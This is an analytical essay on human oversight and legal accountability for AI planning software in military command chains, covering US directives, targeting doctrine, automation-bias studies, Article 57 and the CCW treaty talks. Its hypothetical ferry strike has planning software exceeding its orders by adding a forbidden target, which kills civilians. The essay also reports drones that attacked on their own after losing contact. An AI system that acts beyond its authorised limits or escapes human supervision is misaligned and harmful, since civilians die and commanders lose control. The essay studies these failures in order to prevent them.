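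A rule about the software inside a weapon would not cover software that helps a staff decide where to send it, and this distinction already affects how the Pentagon uses commercial models. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, saying current models are not reliable enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside such weapons. But Bloomberg has reported that the American military used Anthropic's tools in its operations against Iran.

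Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that the military has fielded some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they could act autonomously, and that only policy limits them. The directive forbids commanders to use such a weapon autonomously without the required approval. But since autonomous use would require no change to the hardware, supervisors would have to watch how units use the weapon.

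### An overdue update and a new targeting doctrine

In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 directive is still the latest public version.

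The memorandum suggests what an update might contain. It requires AI systems to respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of "individuals". On that definition, an AI planner that passes orders from the division to the brigade is not part of the chain, however many decisions it makes. The memorandum also calls for systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action. A person on the loop could meet this requirement without approving anything in advance.

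The military's targeting doctrine has moved in the same direction. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it, and the document is unclassified but not publicly available. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and the resulting article, The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, reports that a new chapter on the future of targeting envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

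This is a forecast and does not by itself authorise any weapon. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them.

A later version of the story, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, includes the Pentagon's reply. An official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This can be true of current practice even if the doctrine describes a possible future. It is unclear from the statement which decisions are "critical", or whether they include narrowing down a list of targets.

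Human monitoring also needs people to do it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets and others that support tactical decisions. Three of the 10 officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their projects' requirements did not follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage.

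Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants to field more autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the project's leaders as writing that, if Congress does not legislate, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". From the context, these authorities seem to be powers to buy equipment and manage personnel, which are different from engagement authority. Nothing in the memo allows a machine to approve an attack.

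The command is still a proposal, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about its support in Congress. Even so, the army's guidance of 1 October calls for faster fielding of several autonomous systems, including artillery and other fires, by the 2028 financial year, according to the National Law Review.

### British, NATO and Chinese positions

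The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. The British text therefore accepts limits as a form of control, while the American text is vague on this point. A division commander who restricted a drone to one stretch of river for 48 hours might meet the British requirement without ever seeing the ferry. Britain also prefers a non-binding international agreement on such weapons, according to Guardian reporting cited in Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*.

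Under NATO's 2021 AI strategy, members should use AI with appropriate levels of judgement and care, and keep human responsibility clear. The wording closely follows the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Under both, people should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The strategy does not specify an echelon at which a person has to approve a target, so allies could apply it quite differently in the same operation.

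China has set out its position in papers for United Nations talks, most fully in 2018 and 2022. It describes unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, they act without human intervention throughout the whole process, nobody can stop them once they start, their effects are indiscriminate, and they can learn to exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, the category is very narrow. A drone that an officer can recall would fall outside it, even if the drone picked every target itself. The papers are diplomatic statements, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese commanders must do in practice.

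None of the four positions clearly requires a person to look at the ferry before the drone attacks it. Under the American directive, senior officials would review a drone used in this way, but they would be approving a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone deployed it at that river.

### Can a veto at the end come too late?

Many officials promise that a person will approve every strike, but Annett and Giordano warn that this approval may come too late to matter much. Suppose that at midnight the brigade could capture the ferry, block its landing stage or sink it. At one o'clock the software sends the only boat team elsewhere because another task scores slightly higher. At three it moves the engineers who could have blocked the landing stage. At five, trucks start to board, and the software asks the brigade commander to approve an artillery strike. She can refuse, but her only options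 now are to sink the ferry or let the supplies cross. She never decided against capturing it, and neither of the earlier moves seemed important enough to show her.

Her veto is still worth having. If she sees passengers on board, she can prevent an attack that would kill them. But the example shows that a final veto is not enough to control the operation, because it cannot bring back a better option that has already been lost.

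Requiring approval at every step causes delays. If the plan involves 30 decisions and each approval takes two minutes, the approvals alone take an hour, and a ferry that leaves in 20 minutes will be gone.

One compromise is to require approval only when a decision would close off an option. If three of the 30 decisions do this, the approvals take six minutes. But the software has to recognise those three, which is difficult. Moving the boat team matters only if the commander might want to capture the ferry, and she may not have told anyone that. Simple rules could catch some cases, for example by requiring approval before the planner sends away the last unit able to do a particular job.

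Time pressure also varies. Planned attacks leave time for several approvals, but with a target of opportunity like the ferry, waiting for each extra approval can mean missing the chance to act. An army could therefore require more approvals for planned attacks than for urgent ones, though targets that nobody has examined before would then get the least supervision.

### How carefully do people check?

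The best-known claims about review times come from Gaza. In April 2024 +972 Magazine and Local Call, two linked Israeli news sites, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. He relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to their accounts, reviewers early in the war often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to check that the person was a man, even though the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

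The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. The two accounts are partly about different things, since the officers described what they did and the military described what it required. Records of how long each review took would help settle the matter, but neither account includes them.

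If the officers' account is right, the check could remove only a small share of the mistakes. About 10 of every 100 names would be wrong, and a reviewer who confirms only that the target is male will notice when the system has picked out a woman but never when it has picked out the wrong man.

A high rate of attack does not prove that reviews are this short. American forces claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds, in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, with help from AI, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. But many people work at once, and staffs may have prepared targets long beforehand. If each target needed 20 minutes of one person's time, 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, or 14 reviewers working around the clock. At 20 seconds each, one person could review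 them all in under six hours. An army can have both speed and careful review if it employs enough reviewers, which is a reason for caution about using AI to shrink headquarters.

More time helps only if reviewers use it to question the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed roughly 40 per cent of the events it failed to mention, compared with about 3 per cent for students without it. Many of those with the aid also followed its wrong advice even though the instruments contradicted it. The task and participants differ from those in military targeting, but the reviewer of a target list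 faces a similar temptation to rely on the computer instead of checking the evidence.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a more military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore make officers too trusting of AI. However, the study compared different people rather than following the same people through training, and its participants were members of the public.

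There is less evidence from military staffs. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025. One team could use Donovan, a planning assistant that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the very start, because of problems in earlier games. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked for a plan. The plan looked sound but needed resources the team did not have, and the players took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

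In another exercise that month, army officers had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. They left out Taiwan, and so did the software. Wilcox and Metcalf take the software's omission as a sign that such models cannot reason beyond what they have been given. But the officers made the same omission, so the exercise does not show that the software did worse than they did. It does show a limit of this kind of supervision, because people can reject a bad suggestion but cannot correct for something missing from both the software's suggestions and their own thinking, such as Taiwan or the option of capturing the ferry.

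Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Nobody ran the same game without the assistant for comparison, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but its users could become less alert to the ones that remain.

They recommend that staffs think about a problem before giving it to the software, and that training include watching the software fail. The first suggestion would be easy to apply to targeting. A reviewer could judge the drone's pictures of the ferry before seeing the program's label, so the label could not influence her first impression. This would take longer, but it would give the headquarters two separate assessments to compare.

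Software can also help people to supervise. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that they would like software to automatically compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person. A program that flags a ferry timetable at the target's location gives the reviewer a specific reason to look again, which is more useful than another request for approval.

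### Five points at which people can act

People can set limits, approve a plan, approve each strike, stop an attack that is under way, or recall the weapon altogether. Each gives a different kind of control, and a lost connection affects each one differently:

| Point of control | What it does well | Main weakness | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Covers every later decision | Nobody can foresee every case | Limits still work but may go out of date |
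| Approving a plan | Lets a person compare whole options | Later changes may escape review | The approved plan stands, but nobody can approve a new one |
| Approving each strike | Uses the latest view of the target | Earlier choices may have narrowed the options | The weapon must hold fire or act without approval |
| Stopping an attack | Needs human effort only when something looks wrong | The person must notice in time | Nobody can intervene |
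| Recalling the weapon | Ends the mission when its purpose has changed | Some weapons cannot turn back | Works only if the weapon returns or shuts down by itself |

Whether a supervisor can stop an attack depends heavily on how many machines she has to watch. Bondar and Mande estimate that a typical strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Armies want software that lets one person handle many drones. Suppose an officer monitors 20 drones and each starts a new action every five minutes. She has an average of 15 seconds per action to notice a problem, decide and send the order to stop. She is formally on the loop for all 20, but in practice most actions will go ahead because she has not objected.

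This is command by negation with a machine as the subordinate. The planner could give the human supervisor more time to object by reporting its planned actions earlier, or by waiting longer before attacks that might harm civilians.

When the connection fails, the most important choice is what the weapon does by default. An enemy with a jammer can disarm a weapon that holds fire, or remove all human supervision from one that carries on and chooses its own targets.

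The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing contact. The 2023 text has no such sentence, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon partly serves the same purpose, because it excludes drones intended to choose their own targets after losing contact. An approved autonomous weapon may continue without a connection if it stays within the intended time and area. If it can't, it would have to break off, because it could no longer get input from the operator.

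Some forces may already let drones keep operating without a link to an operator. A commentary in Homeland Security News Wire reports two possible cases. In June 2026 a Ukrainian developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, claimed that 10 drones had lost their link and then used their own AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded from the wreckage that it had guided itself, because it carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator. Bondar and Mande judge that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do the whole job alone, though they also describe Russia as already using fully autonomous systems.

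In a nested force, it also matters which connection fails. If the brigade loses contact with the division but can still reach its drone, the brigade commander can approve, stop or recall an attack within her own authority, but she still can't approve an attack on the ferry, because only the division can do that. If the drone loses contact with the brigade, no commander can reach it, even if all the headquarters can still communicate with each other.

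A recall order from the corps has to pass through the division and the brigade before it reaches the drone. If each of the three links works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the order gets through about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). A direct emergency link from the corps would reduce the three links to one, but it would also let the corps withdraw a weapon that the brigade commander was relying on, perhaps before she knew of the recall.

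An expiry time works even if the drone loses its connection. The division could let the drone search for supply vessels for two hours and then make it return unless someone renews the permission. A shorter period limits how long an outdated order can do harm, but makes the drone more likely to turn back just before the ferry leaves. The period should depend on how quickly the facts might change. Two hours may be reasonable for a closed military depot but too long for a ferry, which passengers can board in five minutes.

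## Who answers for a strike that a machine planned within someone else's order?

The people who planned, approved and carried out the strike answer for their own parts in it, and their state answers for its armed forces. The machine can't be held responsible, because the law gives duties only to people and states. If several people each make a small mistake and none of them means to harm civilians, the state may have broken the law even though no court can convict anybody of a war crime.

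### The ferry accident

Suppose the brigade in the river example plans its attacks with software. After the bridge falls, the software replaces the traffic control post on the list with the car ferry, although the division has not allowed the brigade to add targets. The software can do this because someone left a setting on that replaces outdated targets. The brigade commander sees a revised list of five targets, with the ferry labeled "river crossing (alternate)", and approves the plan in a minute and a half.

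Four minutes before the guns fire, a drone films a group of people boarding a ferry. The operator receives the footage but misses it because he is watching many other feeds. The shells sink the ferry and the six army trucks on it, and kill nine civilians.

The army trucks made the ferry a military target, so the nine deaths do not by themselves prove that the attack was illegal. Its legality depends largely on what people did beforehand to find out who was on board.

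### The duty to take precautions

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main duties. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

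Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must give civilians an effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. In the example, wrecking the empty landing stage during the night might have stopped the trucks just as well.

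The brigade probably failed in its duty, since it had a drone overhead and could feasibly have looked for passengers. The answer would be less clear if the brigade had no drone and the ferry was about to leave, because the article requires only what is feasible.

Software can do some of the planning for a strike, but it cannot bear legal duties. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an international draft on autonomous weapons, says that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". An officer who uses a machine's plan must therefore make sure that someone has carried out the checks the law requires.

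Article 57 does not specify a level of command. When Switzerland joined the protocol, it declared that these duties bound only commanders at battalion level and above, a reservation it withdrew in 2005. Britain understands the duty to cancel an attack as applying only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to do so. The operator could have stopped the guns, but if he had 20 feeds to watch, a court might doubt that he could practically have noticed the passengers.

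The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regards the protocol's main rules on precautions as customary law that binds every state.

### Why command responsibility may not apply

Command responsibility makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Article 87 of the protocol requires commanders to prevent and, where necessary, suppress and report breaches by people under their command. Article 86 does not excuse a superior for a subordinate's breach if she knew about it, or had information that should have led her to expect it, and did not take all feasible measures within her power to prevent or suppress it.

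The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), has a similar rule in Article 28. A military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under her effective command and control if:

- she knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing or about to commit the crimes;
- she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities; and
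- the crimes resulted from her failure to control the forces properly.

The "should have known" standard in Article 28 of the Rome Statute may cover more than Article 86 of Additional Protocol I does. In its Čelebići judgment of 2001, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a superior is liable only if information available to her would have put her on notice. A corps commander who never asked for the software's error reports might escape liability under that test but not under Article 28.

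Both articles presuppose that a subordinate has broken the law. The ICC tries only human beings, and software has no criminal intent. In the ferry case, no human subordinate clearly committed a war crime either. Under the Rome Statute, it is a crime to attack civilians intentionally or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. The brigade commander meant to sink trucks and did not know about the passengers. Without an underlying crime, prosecutors cannot use Article 28 against the corps commander.

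Commanders could still be liable for what they did themselves. A commander who deliberately sets software to kill civilians has used it as a weapon and is as guilty as if she had fired a gun. Recklessness is a harder case. Suppose the brigade commander had read a report that the software had twice added forbidden targets that week, then approved the new list without checking it. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in Galić that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. But the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, which on the usual reading excludes recklessness.

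Under national law, prosecutors could also charge manslaughter or negligent homicide, or a military offence such as dereliction of duty, depending on the country. The army can reprimand officers or remove them from command without a trial.

Accidents without machine planners can end in much the same way. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for another building. The U.S. military took disciplinary or administrative action against 16 people but brought no criminal charges. It concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to strike a hospital.

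### What the state owes

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if they exceed their orders. In the ferry case, it would be responsible even though the division had forbidden new targets. Article 91 of the protocol makes a state that violates the rules liable to pay compensation if the case demands it, and nobody has to prove that a particular officer had a guilty mind.

The state must still have broken a rule to be held responsible. If the brigade had searched the ferry's deck with the drone and missed nine people hidden below, it might have taken every feasible precaution. The families would then have no clear legal right to compensation, though many armies make voluntary payments. Another state also usually has to bring the claim. The Democratic Republic of the Congo took Uganda to the International Court of Justice in 1999 over the war between them, and the court did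 not set the compensation, $325 million, until 2022.

### What each person decided, knew and could have stopped

| Person | Decided | Knew | Could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corps commander | To stop supplies for 48 hours and to let brigades use the software | That the software re-plans, but not that it had chosen the ferry | The use of the software, before the battle |
| Brigade commander | To approve the revised list | That the list contained a "river crossing" | The attack, by asking what the label meant |
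| Operator | To let the guns fire on time | The target's position, but not who was on board | The attack, in its last four minutes |
| Configurer | To leave the replacement setting on | What the setting did, but not that the division had banned additions | The addition, by turning the setting off |
| Developer | To have the setting on by default | That the software had added unlisted targets in tests | The addition, by requiring approval for each new target |

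The brigade commander has the most to answer for under Article 57, since she decided upon the attack. But she did not knowingly defy the division. She thought she was approving a new order for old targets, partly because the label was vague. A fair inquiry would ask whether a careful officer would have opened the file, and whether the commander had time to.

The division commander, who alone could approve a strike on the ferry, never received a request. The corps commander was even further removed from the decision. She approved the mission but did not plan each attack in it, so her responsibility depends mostly on what she knew about the software when she allowed its use. If she had its test reports by then, she may have been negligent months before the ferry sailed.

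It is unclear whether the configurer counts as someone who "plans" an attack. He chose no target, and he may have been a contractor working weeks earlier in another country. But the ferry could become a target only because of his setting. If he had received the division's order and ignored it, the case against him would be much stronger.

The developer may be the hardest to sue. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court protected military contractors from some claims over faulty designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. In the example, the developer's protection might therefore depend on whether it had disclosed its test results.

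### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the underlying problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns while it operates may behave in ways neither could have predicted, even in principle. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

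Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender, and considered three candidates for blame:

1. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could choose the wrong targets. The more autonomous the machine is, the less its choices are theirs.
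2. The commander sent the machine into battle, but her orders did not determine what it chose to attack. Blaming her for that would be unfair.
3. The machine made the choice, but it cannot suffer, so nobody can really punish it.

Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death. He argued that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, and concluded that using them would be unethical.

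Johannes Himmelreich rejects the claim about commanders. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), he argues that a commander can control whether the weapon causes harm even if she cannot control how it behaves in detail. This fits the ferry case fairly well. Although the corps commander could not have predicted that the software would choose this boat that morning, she could have predicted that software free to add targets would eventually add a bad one, and she could have prevented that by banning the replacement setting.

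Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller question whether every death needs someone to blame. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), they argue that the morality of using a weapon depends on whether it distributes risk fairly, and that the public has a duty to regulate how companies design and build it. On this view, if careful testing had shown that the software put civilians in less danger than human planners did, using it could be right even though nobody was to blame for an occasional accident. But the last two sections showed that no such evidence exists for nested planners, and the ferry's passengers never agreed to the risk.

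Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that an objection to one kind of military AI may not apply to another. Sparrow wrote about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, whereas the brigade's software only proposed a list, a commander approved it and an operator could stop the guns. Three of the five people in the table could have prevented the accident by checking one thing. The ferry case therefore involves ordinary carelessness more than unpredictable learning, and responsibility is hard to assign because each person's share of the carelessness is small.

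Governments disagree about whether the law leaves gaps in accountability. Some participants in the international talks on autonomous weapons wanted new rules to close these supposed gaps, according to the talks' chair, ThePrint reported in March 2026.

### Does nesting make the gap wider?

Nesting can widen the gap because it divides knowledge among different people. The configurer knew that the software could add targets, the brigade staff knew that the division had forbidden it, and the drone's pictures showed people boarding. Anyone who had known all three facts would have stopped the attack, but nobody knew them all. A court that tries individuals cannot combine what the members of a headquarters knew to convict the headquarters as a whole.

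When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to determine who is responsible for the result. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, a phrase from Dennis Thompson's 1980 article on public officials. The problem existed long before AI, but machine planners involve more people, such as those who develop and configure them. They also make it harder to trace which step caused an error, because one program can pass an estimate to the next without indicating that it is uncertain.

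Blame may also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied accidents in automated systems, described operators as a "moral crumple zone" (2019). They absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, somewhat as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In the ferry case, an inquiry could easily blame the man who missed four minutes of video and overlook the decision to give him so many feeds.

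Distance also protects senior officers in court. In 2018 the ICC's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had not taken enough account of the difficulties he faced as a remote commander.

Marcus Schulzke draws the opposite conclusion in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013). He points out that a military hierarchy already divides responsibility among levels and limits what each may do. If a machine works inside that hierarchy, he argues, we can attribute its actions to its creators and its civilian and military superiors.

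The ferry case supports Schulzke in one respect. The division had written down that the brigade could not add targets, so investigators could see at once that the software had broken a limit. They could then ask who should have entered that limit into the software. If the only order had been "stop the supplies", the software would not have broken any limit.

A nested order therefore makes responsibility clearer if every limit has a named owner and a named person has to pass it on. Neither is likely if software does the planning at several levels in a row. If the division's planning software had dropped the ban when it wrote the brigade's order, no officer at the brigade could have known about the ban, and no officer at the division would have decided to remove it.

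### Four proposals

| Proposal | Who answers for the ferry | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The commander owns every risk | The commander who accepted the software | The test results she saw and the settings and limits she accepted |
| People are liable by role | Each of the five, for his or her own part | Who changed each setting and when, the developer's warnings, and what each screen showed |
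| The state pays without fault | The state | Proof that its weapon caused the harm, and the names of the victims |
| No re-planning beyond an approved list | Whoever let the software go beyond the list | The signed list, every change to it and the approval for each new target |

A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, by an American with experience in cyber and special operations, argues that commanders must own every authority and every risk. Its reason is that an AI agent, unlike a person whom an army orders into a position, does not become answerable. Annett (2026) similarly argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that faster machine decisions do not make the people in command less accountable.

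Navies already have a similar rule. Under U.S. Navy regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility for her ship is "absolute", and she can lose her post if it runs aground while she is asleep. This works as a rule about careers, but it would be unjust as criminal law because it would send people to prison for things they could not have known.

It also needs a rule about which commander is responsible. If "the commander" means the brigade commander, the corps can impose bad software on her and leave her with the blame. The essay partly addresses this by insisting that units control their own models, so that a commander can examine and train the ones she answers for. Even then, she may find them hard to judge. The essay reports that one AI model solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, but failed twice on a task that takes ten seconds. A commander who had seen only the robotics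 result might reasonably have trusted the model too much.

**Liability by role** is fairer, since each person answers only for their own choices. The configurer would answer for the setting and the brigade commander for her ninety-second approval. But it may lead to only five mild reprimands for nine deaths. It also requires the most detailed records, and the army holds nearly all of them.

**Compensation without fault** does the most for victims' families. Law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a version in *War Torts* (2016). It would make states responsible for "war torts", which are serious violations of humanitarian law, even if no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. A full no-fault scheme would also pay when the army had taken every feasible precaution.

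A 1972 treaty offers a precedent outside war by making a state that launches a space object absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million. States at war are much less likely to cooperate, and a rich army might treat the payments as a running cost. But large enough payments would give the army a reason to find and fix the replacement setting.

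**A ban on re-planning beyond an approved list** would have prevented this accident, and a separate checking program like the one described earlier could enforce it. But a ferry carrying only ammunition would also get through whenever the division could not reply in time. The ban also would not protect civilians who had moved into a target already on the list.

An army could adopt all four, because they serve different purposes. The ban is the easiest to check and the only one that applies before anyone dies. Compensation is the only one that pays the families without first finding someone at fault. The rules about commanders and roles would then mainly decide who loses a post or faces trial, and liability by role is the fairer way to decide this where the records are good enough.

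### The treaty talks

States have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts tried to agree on the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without settling whether it would be binding.

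Under the accountability section of the group's December 2025 draft, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and states must ensure individual accountability, partly by using the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. States must also have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. These provisions do not create a new crime or a right to compensation. *Box V* (2026), a statement by the campaigning coalition Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the wording about machines.

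Under one clause that bears directly on re-planning, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention. In a nested force, the clause's effect depends on whose parameters count. If the software adds the ferry, that is a significant change if the parameters are the division's five targets, but no change if they are the corps's mission to stop supplies on that stretch of river.

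The experts revised the text several times in 2026. Some participants had complained that the December version left out earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. By July the draft required the operation of weapons to be traceable and explainable, which the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomes. Without traceability, investigators could not establish why the ferry was on the list or assign liability by role.

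The ICRC also wanted to restore a limit that negotiators had removed, which allowed autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example of an object outside that category is a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The car ferry is a similar case, so the limit would have ruled out any autonomous attack on it.

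The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September, shows how the text became weaker near the end. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed the paragraph that came closest to addressing developers, under which states would refrain from making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. He also cut back another paragraph, apparently the one on investigations, judging by its position, to avoid interfering in states' internal matters.

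On 4 September, just before the group adopted its report, the chair said that the text's coverage depends on what a system is capable of doing, according to a United Nations transcript. Like the American directive, the text distinguishes between naming a class of targets and picking out a specific group, and it covers systems that choose their own targets within a class. It therefore covers a weapon ordered to attack "any vessel carrying military supplies".

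The December draft covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. That could include planning software connected to guns, but perhaps not if a person must release the guns before they can fire. The draft might still not cover the ferry accident, because a commander approved the list and an operator could stop the guns.

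At the same session, Türkiye stated for the record that it understands the paragraph on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions within parameters a human has already authorised. It does not accept that the text requires constant direct human control. Like the United States, Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it does not accept that the wording reflects customary law binding on every state.

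Other governments disagreed about what to do next. At a preparatory meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and it wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how humans should control these weapons.

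The review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without that mandate. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The parties instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

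Existing humanitarian law still applies to autonomous weapons in the meantime. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can prevent the 2028 instrument from becoming a binding protocol.
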